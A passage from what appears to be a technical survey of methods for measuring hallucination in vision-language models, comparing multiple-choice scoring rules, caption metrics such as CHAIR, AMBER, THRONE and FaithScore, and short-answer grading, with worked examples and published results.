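| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.8% | 67.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.7% | 62.5% |
| OpenFlamingo v2 | 36.7% | 2.6% |

OpenFlamingo seemed to score slightly above chance when the options were in a fixed order, but it could answer almost no questions consistently. The gap between the two LLaVA models grew from 2.1 to 4.7 points.

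The effect persists in newer models, though it is smaller for the strongest ones on some tests. *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) compares the two rules for OpenAI's GPT-5 family. On SITE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-5 fell from 80.1% to 72.4% and the much smaller GPT-5-nano from 71.0% to 48.0%. On the harder MMSI, GPT-5 fell from 41.9% to 26.1%. With four options per question, the correction for guessing would turn 41.9% into 22.5%, so the two remedies give similar scores there. The three GPT-5 models ranked the same under both rules, and the study concludes that a single fixed option order is enough for a fair comparison. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the gaps between them depend on the rule. On SITE, GPT-5 led GPT-5-nano by 9 points under one rule and 24 under the other.

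Circular scoring rotates the options, which keeps a model from scoring well by favoring a letter or position, but it doesn't prevent guesses based on the wording. On a four-option question, a model that picks letters at random passes all four rounds 0.4% of the time, and one that always answers "A" never passes. But a model that guesses the same content in every round, such as "a frisbee" because dogs catch frisbees, passes 25% of the time if the guess is arbitrary and more often if it is a good one.

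Researchers still score MMBench this way, as in *Learning from Another Angle* (2026). LongHalQA uses a remedy that takes less computation, shuffling the options once for each question. This spreads the correct answers across the option letters but doesn't test whether the model would choose the same answer if the options were in a different order.

### Changing the labels

Rosenthal and colleagues tested whether rotation is enough. They changed only the typography of the options, using four sets of labels (A, a, 1 or I), four ways of marking them off (a dot, a colon, one bracket or two) and three separators (a comma, a semicolon or a new line). They ran seven open models on five benchmarks in all 48 resulting layouts, which have the same meaning, and rotated the options throughout.

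The rankings changed often. In their most striking example, LLaVA-OneVision, an open model from 2024, went from second-lowest to first on A-OKVQA, with a difference of nearly 50 points. Their full results also give the share of outputs that were valid labels, which helps to explain such swings. These are for LLaVA-OneVision on A-OKVQA, with each option on a new line:

| Labels | Accuracy | Outputs that were valid labels |
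|---|---|---|
| A. B. C. D. | 91.1% | 100% |
| I. II. III. IV. | 59.9% | 99.4% |
| (a) (b) (c) (d) | 42.4% | 47.5% |

The bottom row is one side of the 50-point example, and more than half of its outputs were unreadable under exact matching. About 89% of the readable ones were right, nearly the same as in the top row. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that failures to follow instructions play only a minor role overall, but here they account for most of the drop. A less strict parser might have recovered much of the lost accuracy.

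The result with Roman numerals is better evidence of a real effect, because accuracy fell by 31 points and the model went from first to last of the seven even though almost every output was readable. Rosenthal and colleagues found that the model strongly preferred particular labels when they were Roman numerals.

Most shifts are much smaller. On V\*Bench, which tests small details in large images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 72.7% and 81.7% depending on the layout. The 32B version varied less, from 78.9% to 81.5%, but the 7B version still beat it in 7 of the 48 layouts. GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8%. V\*Bench has only 192 questions before rotation, so four points is about eight questions. A difference of that size between two models on a leaderboard may come from the layout.

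One cause is how models split text into tokens. Some turn "(A" into a single token, so the separate "A" token that the model has to output never appears in the question. In the layouts where this happened, accuracy was on average 43 points lower for LLaVA-1.5 and 31 points lower for LLaVA-OneVision, but slightly higher for Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4. Gemma-3 always keeps the label separate, and its scores varied least. This matters because MMMU, a widely used set of college-level questions with images, labels its options "(A)".

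Models also pick out some labels more decisively than others. Rosenthal and colleagues tracked the parts of the model that copy a label from the question into the answer and measured how much more attention went to the top label than to the runner-up. Sets of labels with a larger gap also had higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.93 on both benchmarks they examined. The names of Greek letters worked better than numbers even though hardly any test uses them as labels, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation.

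No remedy fully solves the problem. Correcting for each label's prior probability brought the A-OKVQA ranking closer to the average over all 48 layouts, but still ranked only four of the seven models correctly. Picking each model's best layout on a small benchmark and reusing it elsewhere prevented the worst drops in score but didn't reliably raise scores. Benchmark builders should at least publish the exact layout and check that every label is still a separate token after tokenization.

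### Answering without the picture

A model can work out the answer to a multiple-choice question from the words alone. The standard check is to ask the same questions without the image. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. With four options per question, correcting for guessing gives an estimated share of about 36% that the model worked out from the text.

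Blind answers have at least two sources, patterns in the benchmark and general knowledge. To separate them, the same study trains a text-only model on the questions and answers from one part of a benchmark, then tests it on the rest. If the score rises, the benchmark contains patterns that a model can learn without visual input. Training raised the blind score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 points on CV-Bench, which both use questions made from templates. Removing the most predictable VSI-Bench questions lowered a trained model's blind score from 44.7% to 32.0%. Training barely helped on MMMU, where GPT-4o's blind answers probably come from general knowledge, which is harder to remove.

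Prior knowledge is a particular problem for tests of truthfulness, because the usual answer is often the one a hallucinating model would give. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the colour of a sidewalk, where the wording and options favour grey. A model can answer correctly without looking at the image. Only a photo of a red sidewalk would distinguish a model that looks from one that assumes, and ReactBench uses a skateboard with its wheels removed for the same reason.

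Several recent studies report high blind scores, but their measures need careful interpretation. The mirage score in *MIRAGE* (2026) is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. It was above 50% for every pair of model and benchmark tested, which means that blind accuracy was always larger than the improvement from adding the images. But blind accuracy includes lucky guesses. On a four-option test, a model that learns nothing from the text still gets 25% on average by guessing, so if it gets 50% with the images, its mirage score is 50%.

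*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) counts a question as answerable without the image if at least one of five commercial models gets it right. By this test, 46.1% of questions across ten domains were answerable. The test is easy to pass by chance, since five independent random guesses on a four-option question would include the right answer 76% of the time. The variation between domains is more informative. Adding the image improved accuracy by only about 1 point in one domain and by 77 in another, so an average over the whole benchmark mixes questions that need the image with questions that don't.

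MMBench tries to exclude questions that can be answered without the image. Several language models, including GPT-4, were given only the text, and a person reviewed every question that more than half of them answered correctly. GPT-4 then scored just 2.9% on the finished test without images, but it had helped choose which questions to remove, and circular scoring fails a model on a question if even one of its four guesses is inconsistent. A newer model that knows more may well be able to answer questions without images that the filter missed.

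### When the options alone are enough

A further test is to hide the question as well. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) gave four language models only the answer options from three text-only benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, without the question or the image. On MMMU-Pro, a version of MMMU with ten options, it reached 51% accuracy on questions it hadn't trained on, compared with 10% by chance.

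Distractors written by a language model seem to make guessing easier. On MMLU, a text-only set of exam questions with four options each, the trained model got 39%, where chance is 25%. For MMLU-Pro, GPT-4-Turbo added distractors to bring the total to ten options, and the trained model got 41%, where chance is 10%. The model did better despite having more options because the new ones were recognisably different from the right answers.

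These results show that the clues exist but don't show that models use them in a normal test. Without the training, the same Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and Chandak and colleagues accept that a model which can see the question need not rely on the clues. Still, a score that a model could have earned from the clues alone is poor evidence that it looked at the image.

TruthfulQA, a text-only benchmark of common misconceptions, shows how hard such clues are to remove. In its original multiple-choice form, several distractors often repeated the same falsehood in different words, so the true answer was the odd one out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% without using the question. In response, the TruthfulQA team released a two-option version, described in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, and tried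 to keep its true and false answers similar in length and style. Chandak and colleagues' options-only model still got 83% on it. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy using only six features of the wording, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Negation was the main clue. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. This is natural in a test of misconceptions, where the truth is often "No, that's a myth", but it lets a model score above chance without knowing the facts. After Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern, leaving 476 of 790, the same six features did barely better than chance.

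### Rewriting the questions without options

A more thorough remedy is to take the options away. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, first measured how much options help by adding them. They took VisualSimpleQA, a set of factual questions about images with free-form answers, and gave each question five distractors. If a model could use the options only for random guesses, its score would be

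open accuracy + (1 − open accuracy) × 1/6

which is the guessing formula run backwards. A model with 40% on the open questions would get 50%. Open and commercial models alike did much better than this, so the options gave them more than a chance to guess. Some of the excess is ordinary recognition. People who can't recall the name of a painter may still know it when they see it on a list.

Going the other way is harder, because many questions make no sense without their options. "Which of the following statements are true?" is an obvious case, and Liu, Li and colleagues found that only 44.1% of MMMU's validation questions could stand alone. Their system, ReVeL, therefore sorts the questions into four groups and has a language model rewrite each group differently:

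| Type of answer | Original question | Rewritten question | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Choose the efficiency and power of a cooling system from three pairs of values | Give both numbers, with power in kilowatts | Compare the numbers |
| Keyword | Choose the maker of the vehicle from a list | Name the maker | Accept any stored variant, such as "BMW" or "BMW AG" |
| Short phrase | Complete "Goya created this work while..." | What professional position did Goya hold at the time? | Judge model |
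| Depends on the options | Choose the statement that describes what the car is doing | Mark each of the five statements true or false | Compare the whole list |

Only the short phrases need a judge model. They make up 4% to 28% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. On 600 sampled responses, combining rules with a judge model was right 98.5% of the time, compared with 97.3% for a judge model alone.

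Scores fell on every benchmark. Liu, Li and colleagues describe the difference as inflation of up to 20 points, but part of it is just the loss of lucky guesses. The last column below applies their own formula to the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with the usual number of options in each benchmark:

| Benchmark | With options | Rewritten | Drop | Rewritten score plus random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
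| MMMU (4 options) | 51.9% | 31.9% | 20.0 | 48.9% |
| MME-RealWorld (5 options) | 44.8% | 32.8% | 12.0 | 46.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, text only (10 options) | 49.1% | 39.0% | 10.1 | 45.1% |

Random guessing accounts for about 17 points of the 20-point drop on MMMU and for the whole drop on MME-RealWorld. On MMLU-Pro it accounts for 6 of the 10 points, which fits Chandak and colleagues' finding that the model-written distractors there reveal a lot about the correct answer. On EMMA, a set of science problems with images, the score fell from 28.9% to 10.2%. For this model, then, the drops on the image benchmarks don't show much leakage from the options. Correcting scores for guessing would remove most of the inflation.

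The training results are a stronger argument against options. Liu, Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, to train the same model on multiple-choice questions. Its MMMU score with options rose from 51.9% to 58.3%, but its score on the rewritten questions fell from 31.9% to 25.3%. Training on rewritten questions instead raised both scores, to 56.4% and 37.0%. Training on multiple-choice questions may therefore make a model better at picking from options but worse at answering without them.

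### What a fixed set of options makes possible

Multiple-choice questions have one advantage over free-form ones: the benchmark's builder knows exactly which false answers a model can choose. TruthfulVQA uses this to measure how far misleading questions can sway a model, with three levels of increasingly deceptive questions. A second-level question might ask roughly how far the sun is from a person's foot, in a photo where the two only appear close together. At least five people reviewed every item.

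Fang and colleagues tested more than 50 models from 2025 and earlier:

| Level | Mean accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1: plain question | 81.85% | 76% |
| 2: misleading cue | 55.37% | 40% |
| 3: false premises | 44.96% | 27% |

The last column assumes that a model which doesn't know the answer guesses at random, so it is least reliable at levels 2 and 3, where the question pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. The averages also hide large differences between models. Fang and colleagues report that most models averaged between 68% and 79% over the three levels, but the figures in the table average only 61%, which implies that the rest scored much lower.

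Accuracy can't show a model that still gives the right answer but has become much less sure of it. Fang and colleagues therefore also measure a margin. Before a model turns its preferences into probabilities, it gives each letter a raw score called a logit. The margin is the logit of the right option minus the logit of the strongest wrong one:

margin = logit(right option) − highest logit among the wrong options

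Suppose that for the plain frisbee question a model scores "frisbee" 6 and "ball" 4, with the other two options lower. The margin is 2, which makes "frisbee" about seven times as probable as "ball". After a misleading introduction about a game of fetch, the scores might be 5 and 5.5, so the margin is −0.5 and the model answers "ball". The margin fell by 2.5 points, 1 from the lower score for "frisbee" and 1.5 from the higher score for "ball". Two models' margins could fall by the same amount for different reasons, and accuracy alone would not distinguish them.

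Logits have different scales in different models, so Fang and colleagues divide the margin by the distance between the highest and lowest of the four logits, which gives a score between −1 and 1. Misleading cues at level 2 lowered the score of QVQ-72B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, by 0.89. The scores of two smaller reasoning models, Mulberry-Qwen2-VL-7B and Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, fell by 0.71 and 0.53. All three drops were larger than those of the ordinary chat models from which the reasoning models were developed. The measure only works for models whose logits are available. It is also affected by a model's bias toward a particular letter, so averaging it over rotated options would make it more reliable.

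LongHalQA uses options so that no judge model is needed to grade free text. The model reads the beginning of a description and chooses how it should continue. In one example, the description begins with a table set with blue and yellow patterned plates. Two of the four continuations describe four plates and two describe five, with different accounts of what is on them, and only one matches the photo. There are 2,139 such questions. Qiu and colleagues report that the results follow similar trends to those from letting models continue the text freely.

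It is still a different task, because the model can't add a falsehood of its own. In the example, a model could also use the text alone to discard any continuation that contradicts the opening.

The other 4,346 questions in LongHalQA ask whether a finished text matches the image. One option is "yes", and the other three are "no", each with a different reason. This checks whether the model can locate the error, which a plain yes/no question can't do. But 38% of the texts are correct, so a model that always picks the "yes" option scores 38% instead of the 25% expected from random guessing. For the short texts about single objects, it scores 47%.

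## Open image descriptions and how false statements in them are counted

An open description, unlike a multiple-choice answer, can contain any false statement, so the scorer has to find the statements before deciding which are false. Scoring methods differ in what they count as a statement (a word that names an object, an object the text implies, or any small claim) and in what they check it against.

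### How CHAIR counts absent objects

CHAIR only counts objects, and only the 80 types that annotators marked in COCO photos. Rohrbach and colleagues score a caption in four steps:

1. Split the caption into words and make plurals singular.
2. Look up each word in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. Two-word names get separate treatment, so that a "hot dog" doesn't count as a dog.
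3. Compare the objects found with a list of what is in the photo.
4. Compute two rates over the whole test.

CHAIRi = false objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one false object / all captions

The list in the third step combines COCO's object labels with the objects named in captions that people wrote for the same photo. The labels cover dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables. The captions leave out many plainly visible things. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone raised the measured hallucination rate, because objects that were in the photo got counted as hallucinated.

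They introduced CHAIR because the usual caption scores, which reward similarity to human captions, often failed to penalize invented objects. On one such score, CIDEr, the caption with the imaginary bench got 0.87 for the photo of a woman on the phone, while a correct caption got 0.54. Training a captioning system directly on CIDEr raised its score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of its captions with a false object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

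The "s" in CHAIRs stands for sentence, because captions in 2018 were single sentences of about nine words. Recent papers such as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) compute CHAIRs over whole descriptions of up to 512 tokens, which are more likely to contain a false object because they are longer. If each object a model mentions has an independent 5% chance of being false, a caption with two objects has a 10% chance of containing a false one, and a description with ten objects has a 40% chance. The systems of 2018 put a false object in 7% to 18% of their captions. Chen, Yang and colleagues measured 49% for LLaVA-1.5, which isn't comparable with the 2018 figures because its descriptions are far longer.

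The usual test today, as in *Look Carefully* (2026), takes 500 random COCO photos and asks for a detailed description of each. (The exact wording of the request affects the length of the description and therefore the score.)

### Why a falsehood rate needs coverage beside it

The photo of the dog contains three COCO objects: a dog, a frisbee and a person. Here are four possible descriptions of it:

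| Objects named | CHAIRi | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, frisbee, bench, car | 2/4 = 0.5 | 2/3 = 67% |
| Dog, frisbee | 0/2 = 0 | 2/3 = 67% |
| None ("A park scene") | 0/0, no object to score | 0/3 = 0% |
| Dog, frisbee, person, bench | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/3 = 100% |

CHAIR rightly gives the second description a better score than the first, which adds only falsehoods. It can't score the third, because "park" isn't one of the 80 object types. If a model wrote "A park scene" for every photo except one, where it correctly named a dog, its CHAIRi over the whole test would be 0/1, a perfect score. Kaul and colleagues use a similar example to criticise the measure.

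The score also depends on how researchers average the results. Pooling the objects from the first three descriptions gives 2 false out of 6, or 0.33. Averaging the rates of the individual descriptions gives 0.25 if the empty description is left out and 0.17 if it counts as zero. Rohrbach and colleagues' formula pools the objects, but Kaul and colleagues note that published scores are typically averages over images.

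The second and fourth descriptions are harder to rank, because one has no errors and the other leaves nothing out. Which is better depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which some visually impaired people preferred correct captions and others preferred complete ones. A falsehood rate alone always favours the shorter description.

Measuring coverage matters most for methods that claim to reduce hallucination, because a model that says less also hallucinates less. *MINT* (2025) reports that one such method, PAI, greatly reduced false objects in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions but made the model worse at picking up what was in the image. Some papers therefore report a second metric alongside CHAIR. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) adds recall, which is the same as coverage here, and *Attention Reallocation* (2025) adds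 a coverage score called Cover.

AMBER, a benchmark that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, built from 1,004 images, has coverage among its standard measures. Annotators listed every visible object in each image, including background such as the floor, and a separate set of absent objects that a model might imagine there. The full vocabulary has 337 object types. A program extracts the nouns from the model's description, drops those outside the vocabulary (such as "picture" or "side") and computes four measures:

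- **CHAIR:** the share of mentioned objects that are absent.
- **Cover:** the share of the objects in the image that the description mentions.
- **Hal:** the share of descriptions with at least one absent object.
- **Cog:** the share of mentioned objects that are on the list of things a model might imagine.

For the first description of the dog photo, CHAIR is 50%, Cover is 67% and Hal is 100%. If the annotators had listed the bench as a likely mistake but not the car, Cog would be 25%.

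AMBER also has yes/no questions, and its combined score is an average across the two formats:

AMBER Score = ½ × (1 − CHAIR + F1)

The F1 comes from the yes/no questions, with "no" rather than "yes" as the positive answer. Cover isn't in the formula, so a model loses nothing for leaving things out. These are the results for five of the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, all from 2023:

| Model | CHAIR | Cover | Hal | Cog | Yes/no F1 | AMBER Score |
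|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 4.6 | 67.1 | 30.7 | 2.6 | 87.4 | 91.4 |
| Qwen-VL | 5.5 | 49.4 | 23.6 | 1.9 | 84.9 | 89.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.8 | 52.2 | 38.2 | 4.4 | 81.7 | 86.5 |
| CogVLM | 5.6 | 57.2 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 72.3 | 83.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 13.6 | 63.0 | 65.3 | 11.3 | 64.7 | 75.6 |

InstructBLIP has a higher combined AMBER Score than CogVLM even though its descriptions were worse on all four measures. The yes/no questions affect the score more than the descriptions do because models differ much more on them. Across the nine models, yes/no F1 ranges from 18.9 to 87.4 and CHAIR only from 4.6 to 21.6, so F1 can change the score by 34 points and CHAIR by less than 9. Ranking the models by AMBER Score gives the same order as ranking them by yes/no F1 alone. The combined score is therefore a poor guide to the quality of descriptions, which is better judged from the separate columns.

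The two falsehood rates can disagree. A smaller share of the objects GPT-4V named were false than of those Qwen-VL named, but more of GPT-4V's descriptions contained a false object, because it named about 36% more of what was in the images. Wang and colleagues also cut descriptions off at different lengths and found that coverage (Cover) and the share of descriptions with a false object (Hal) both rose as the text got longer. False objects appeared mostly in the middle and later parts. A fair comparison of two models would therefore hold length or coverage fixed, which a single CHAIR score doesn't do.

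### Where word matching fails

CHAIR treats the name of an object in a description as a claim that the object is in the photo. Kaul and colleagues give two examples of errors this causes. "Seat" is a synonym for "chair" in CHAIR's list, so a description of a "toilet seat" counts as mentioning a chair. And when a model described the fruit in a shop as an inviting sight for shoppers, CHAIR counted an invented person, although the sentence doesn't mean that anyone is there. By the same logic, CHAIR would count an invented bench if a model correctly wrote "There is no bench."

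AMBER's noun extraction has similar problems. In Wang and colleagues' examples, it may mistake the colour "orange" for the fruit and count the water in "water bottle" as a separate object.

Word matching also misses real errors. Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, point out that CHAIR's synonym list groups goose and duck as "bird", so a model that calls a goose a duck is marked correct. The list also groups man and child as "person". CHAIR doesn't count an invented guitar as an error, because guitars aren't among its 80 object types.

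These failures matter more now than in 2018, when captions were short and literal. Modern descriptions are about ten times as long, according to Kaul and colleagues, with a much wider vocabulary and more remarks about mood, purpose and what might happen next.

### THRONE: asking language models what a description implies

Kaul and colleagues designed THRONE to use small language models instead of a word search. The model under test gets the same neutral request, "Describe this image in detail," for all 5,000 photos in COCO's validation set. The small models then read each description, without seeing the photo, and answer a yes/no question about each of the 80 object types. They can recognise that "an inviting sight for shoppers" doesn't mean anyone is in the shop.

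Small language models also make mistakes, and their answers can change with the wording of the question. THRONE therefore uses three sizes of FLAN-T5, an open model from Google, and three questions about each object: whether it is in the image, whether the text implies it, and whether the text explicitly mentions it. This gives nine votes per object, or 3.6 million answers for each model tested. THRONE counts an object as mentioned if all nine votes are "yes" and as not mentioned if all nine are "no", and it discards mixed results.

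For most models, 2% to 4% of answers are discarded, which Kaul and colleagues consider low. But at 2.4%, about two of the 80 answers per photo are discarded, and a typical photo contains only about three of the 80 object types. The discarded cases seem to include many false objects. Under a simple majority vote, which discards nothing, MiniGPT-4's precision falls from 81.7% to 74.8%. Requiring unanimity thus makes descriptions look more truthful, though the ranking of models hardly changes.

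THRONE then compares the votes with COCO's labels and calculates precision and recall. It does this for each object type separately and averages the results, so that people and chairs don't swamp rarer things. The main score combines the two averages in an F-score with a parameter β:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1 this is the ordinary F1. THRONE uses β = 0.5, which gives precision more weight because false objects are what it is meant to measure. The choice settles the contest between the two better descriptions of the dog photo:

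| Objects named | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, frisbee | 100% | 67% | 80% | 91% |
| Dog, frisbee, person, bench | 75% | 100% | 86% | 79% |

F1 is higher for the complete description with one false object, while F0.5 is higher for the shorter one with none. "A park scene" scores zero on both, which fixes the loophole in CHAIR. The combined score can still hide a trade-off between precision and recall. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 had nearly the same F0.5 (76.1 and 75.5), but InstructBLIP's recall was ten points higher and its precision almost three points lower.

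The eleven models tested were all from 2024 or earlier, and even for the best, roughly one in every five or six objects mentioned was not in the image. Every model's F0.5 was lower on Objects365, which has a larger vocabulary. The models ranked in much the same order there, with a correlation of 0.90 after Kaul and colleagues left out one outlier.

To check THRONE against people, Kaul and colleagues took 165 descriptions, 110 where THRONE and CHAIR disagreed and 55 where they agreed. A person judged which objects each description really claimed to be there:

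| | Wrong judgements by THRONE | Wrong judgements by CHAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Where the methods disagreed | 30 of 376 (8.0%) | 111 of 477 (23.3%) |
| Where they agreed | 4 of 157 (2.5%) | 4 of 157 (2.5%) |

The methods disagreed on 30% of all descriptions. Weighting the rows accordingly, Kaul and colleagues estimate that THRONE's precision in judging hallucinations is 96%, against 91% for CHAIR. THRONE's error rate is therefore about half of CHAIR's, though the sample was small. Because CHAIR made more judgements in the descriptions where the methods disagreed, weighting by judgement instead of by description would put its error rate closer to 11% and leave THRONE's at about 4%.

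Most of THRONE's remaining errors come from COCO's definitions of object types. The type "tv" includes computer monitors, for example, but a language model will classify a description that mentions only a monitor as having no TV. THRONE also depends on correct labels in COCO, but Neuhaus and Hein's relabelling showed that some are wrong. It can't detect false statements about objects that are in the image, such as calling a brown dog white.

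*Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (2025) uses a similar method with one stronger model, GPT-4o, which is given the caption and the questions from POPE. This takes far fewer questions, but Kaul and colleagues found that sampling objects as POPE does raised THRONE scores by about 11 points on average, because that sampling skips most of the absent objects.

### Beyond 80 types of object

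Open-vocabulary methods accept any object word. OpenCHAIR, a benchmark by Ben-Kish and colleagues, uses images generated from captions so that their contents are known in advance. A language model writes captions with unusual objects, and an image generator turns each caption into a picture. One caption describes a dog dressed as a human with a wig and eyeglasses. People removed the 3% of pairs where the picture didn't match the caption or the quality was poor, which left about 5,000 pictures with about 2,400 types of object.

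To score a model's description, a program picks out the objects mentioned, and a language model checks whether a picture with the original caption would contain each one. This method needs no synonym list, so it can match a chihuahua to a dog without also matching a duck to a goose.

People checked over 400 of these decisions for each benchmark. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on real objects and the accuracy on false ones, so the many real objects don't dominate the score. On this measure, OpenCHAIR scored 93% to 95%, depending on the captioning model, and CHAIR scored 77% to 90%. *ALOHa* (2024), which matches objects by similarity of meaning, correctly found 13.6% more hallucinated objects than CHAIR on COCO captions and 30.8% more on nocaps, a collection with objects outside COCO's categories.

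OpenCHAIR's weakness is that its reference is one short caption. If the caption is "A group of mushrooms in the forest" and the image generator also drew a fallen log, a model that correctly mentions the log may be marked wrong. Ben-Kish and colleagues acknowledge this. Newer uses of the benchmark reduce the problem. In *AdaIAT* (2026), for example, the judge can answer "uncertain", and uncertain objects are excluded from the rate. This avoids penalizing true details that the caption omits, but it also excludes invented objects that the caption neither supports nor rules out.

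A short reference list can greatly inflate a hallucination rate. Tu, Hu and Sang (2024), in *ODE*, applied AMBER's measures to newly generated images, each built around two main concepts such as a dog and a frisbee. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR score rose from 7.7% on AMBER's own images to 38.9% on generated images of common pairs. Tu and colleagues suspect that models had seen the older images in training, and they found that models performed worse on recent internet photos than on COCO photos. But LLaVA-1.5's coverage also rose, from 50.4% to 77.7%. If the model had simply been worse at seeing the new images, its coverage should have fallen. Short lists would explain both changes, because they are easy to cover and they omit true background details, which are then counted as hallucinations. The new images may also be harder, but the fivefold increase isn't good evidence of how much harder.

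*OVFact* (2025) checks long captions against the image itself. A language model extracts the things a caption mentions, and vision tools then look for them in the image. The method needs no reference caption, and it uses a vocabulary of 2,792 concepts to measure coverage as well as accuracy. Its judgements can only be as good as the vision tools, so a small or partly hidden object that a tool misses could be counted as invented.

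### From objects to every claim

Many false statements are about something other than whether an object exists, such as its color, number or position. "The dog is white", "Two people are watching" and "The person is in front of the dog" are all false of the photo, but checking the description against a list of objects would catch none of them. *FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023) checks all such claims in three steps.

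First, a program splits the text at its punctuation, and ChatGPT labels each piece as descriptive or analytical. Analytical pieces, such as "The dog must be having fun", aren't checked. ChatGPT then breaks the descriptive pieces into atomic facts, the smallest claims that can be true or false by themselves. Finally, an image-reading model checks each fact against the picture, and the score is the share of facts that pass.

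Take the sentence "A brown dog leaps for a red frisbee beside a bench", and suppose that the frisbee is yellow:

| Atomic fact | True? |
|---|---|
| There is a dog | Yes |
| The dog is brown | Yes |
| There is a frisbee | Yes |
| The frisbee is red | No |
| The dog is leaping for the frisbee | Yes |
| There is a bench | No |
| The dog is beside the bench | No |

FaithScore would be 4/7, or 57%. CHAIR would count one false object out of three and miss the colour error. But FaithScore counts the bench as two false facts, and would count more if the model had also described the bench's colour and material. How a text is split into claims therefore affects how heavily one mistake counts.

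Jing and colleagues also computed the share of descriptive pieces without any false fact, and the ranking of models changed with the unit they counted. Among six models, LLaVA came second by facts and fourth by pieces, while mPLUG-Owl ranked higher by pieces than by facts.

FaithScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.48, much higher than CHAIR's 0.17. The comparison somewhat favours FaithScore, because annotators produced the ratings by counting false atomic facts, starting from ChatGPT's list of facts.

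Each step can also go wrong. ChatGPT labelled 91% of the pieces correctly, and any false claim that it labels analytical is never checked. The best image-reading model judged 85% of the facts correctly. If its errors were equally common on true and false facts, a flawless description would score only 85%. That model, LLaVA-1.5, also came first in the ranking it was used to produce. A model that checks its own descriptions may well repeat the mistakes it made when writing them.

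FaithScore doesn't measure coverage, as Jing and colleagues admit, and it also favours answers that say little. InstructBLIP's score fell from 0.90 for answers that named one object to 0.66 for answers that named ten. Jing and colleagues suggest publishing the average answer length alongside the score, but length is a poor substitute for coverage because a long description can be mostly about one object or repeat itself.

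Later benchmarks test the programs that check captions. *HalDec-Bench* (2025) tests whether they can detect hallucinations, and *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tests whether they can locate errors in long captions. Mickus and colleagues had three people mark the exact false words in each answer and classify each error as an invention, a wrong description of something real, misread text or a miscount. This method covers errors that CHAIR and OpenCHAIR can't detect, and it avoids counting one object, such as a bench, several times.

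It also shows that people don't always agree on what is false. The annotators agreed most on mistakes people had written on purpose and least on randomly chosen model outputs, which are what a benchmark of descriptions has to score.

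## Short free-form answers graded against one reference

A short-answer question asks for one fact, so the scorer only has to decide whether the model's answer agrees with the reference answer, rather than find and check every claim in a long description. The usual scoring methods give very different marks to the same answers, and some favour false answers over true ones.

### Four answers about a frisbee

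The question for the dog photo is what the dog is catching, and the reference answer is "frisbee". Suppose again that the frisbee is yellow. Under the simplest scoring rule, exact match, a program gives credit only if the answer is identical to the reference, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. A more lenient version gives credit if the reference appears anywhere in the answer.

Token F1 gives an answer partial credit for words it shares with the reference. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. ROUGE, a family of measures designed for grading summaries, also counts shared words or word sequences.

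The last column below shows what a judge model would decide under the rules that *SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses for its judge, GPT-4o. SimpleVQA has 2,025 factual questions about images, roughly half in English and half in Chinese. The judge receives the reference answer but not the image, and labels each response "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted".

| Answer | True of the photo? | Exact match | Contains "frisbee" | Token F1 | Judge shown the reference |
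|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a flying disc" | Yes | No credit | No credit | 0 | Correct |
| "a toy" | Yes, but vague | No credit | No credit | 0 | Not attempted |
| "a red frisbee" | Wrong colour | No credit | Credit | 0.67 | Correct |
| "a frisbee thrown from the bench" | No bench | No credit | Credit | 0.40 | Correct |

Without its article, "a red frisbee" has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. ROUGE usually keeps articles, which would lower the last two scores to 0.50 and 0.29.

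Exact match rejects all four answers. Lenient matching and token F1 give credit only to the two that contain a falsehood, the red frisbee and the bench. The judge correctly accepts the flying disc, but it also accepts those two because neither contradicts the reference, "frisbee". It marks "a toy" as "not attempted" because the answer neither contains the reference nor contradicts it, even though it is an attempt.

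### Closer to the reference, further from the photo

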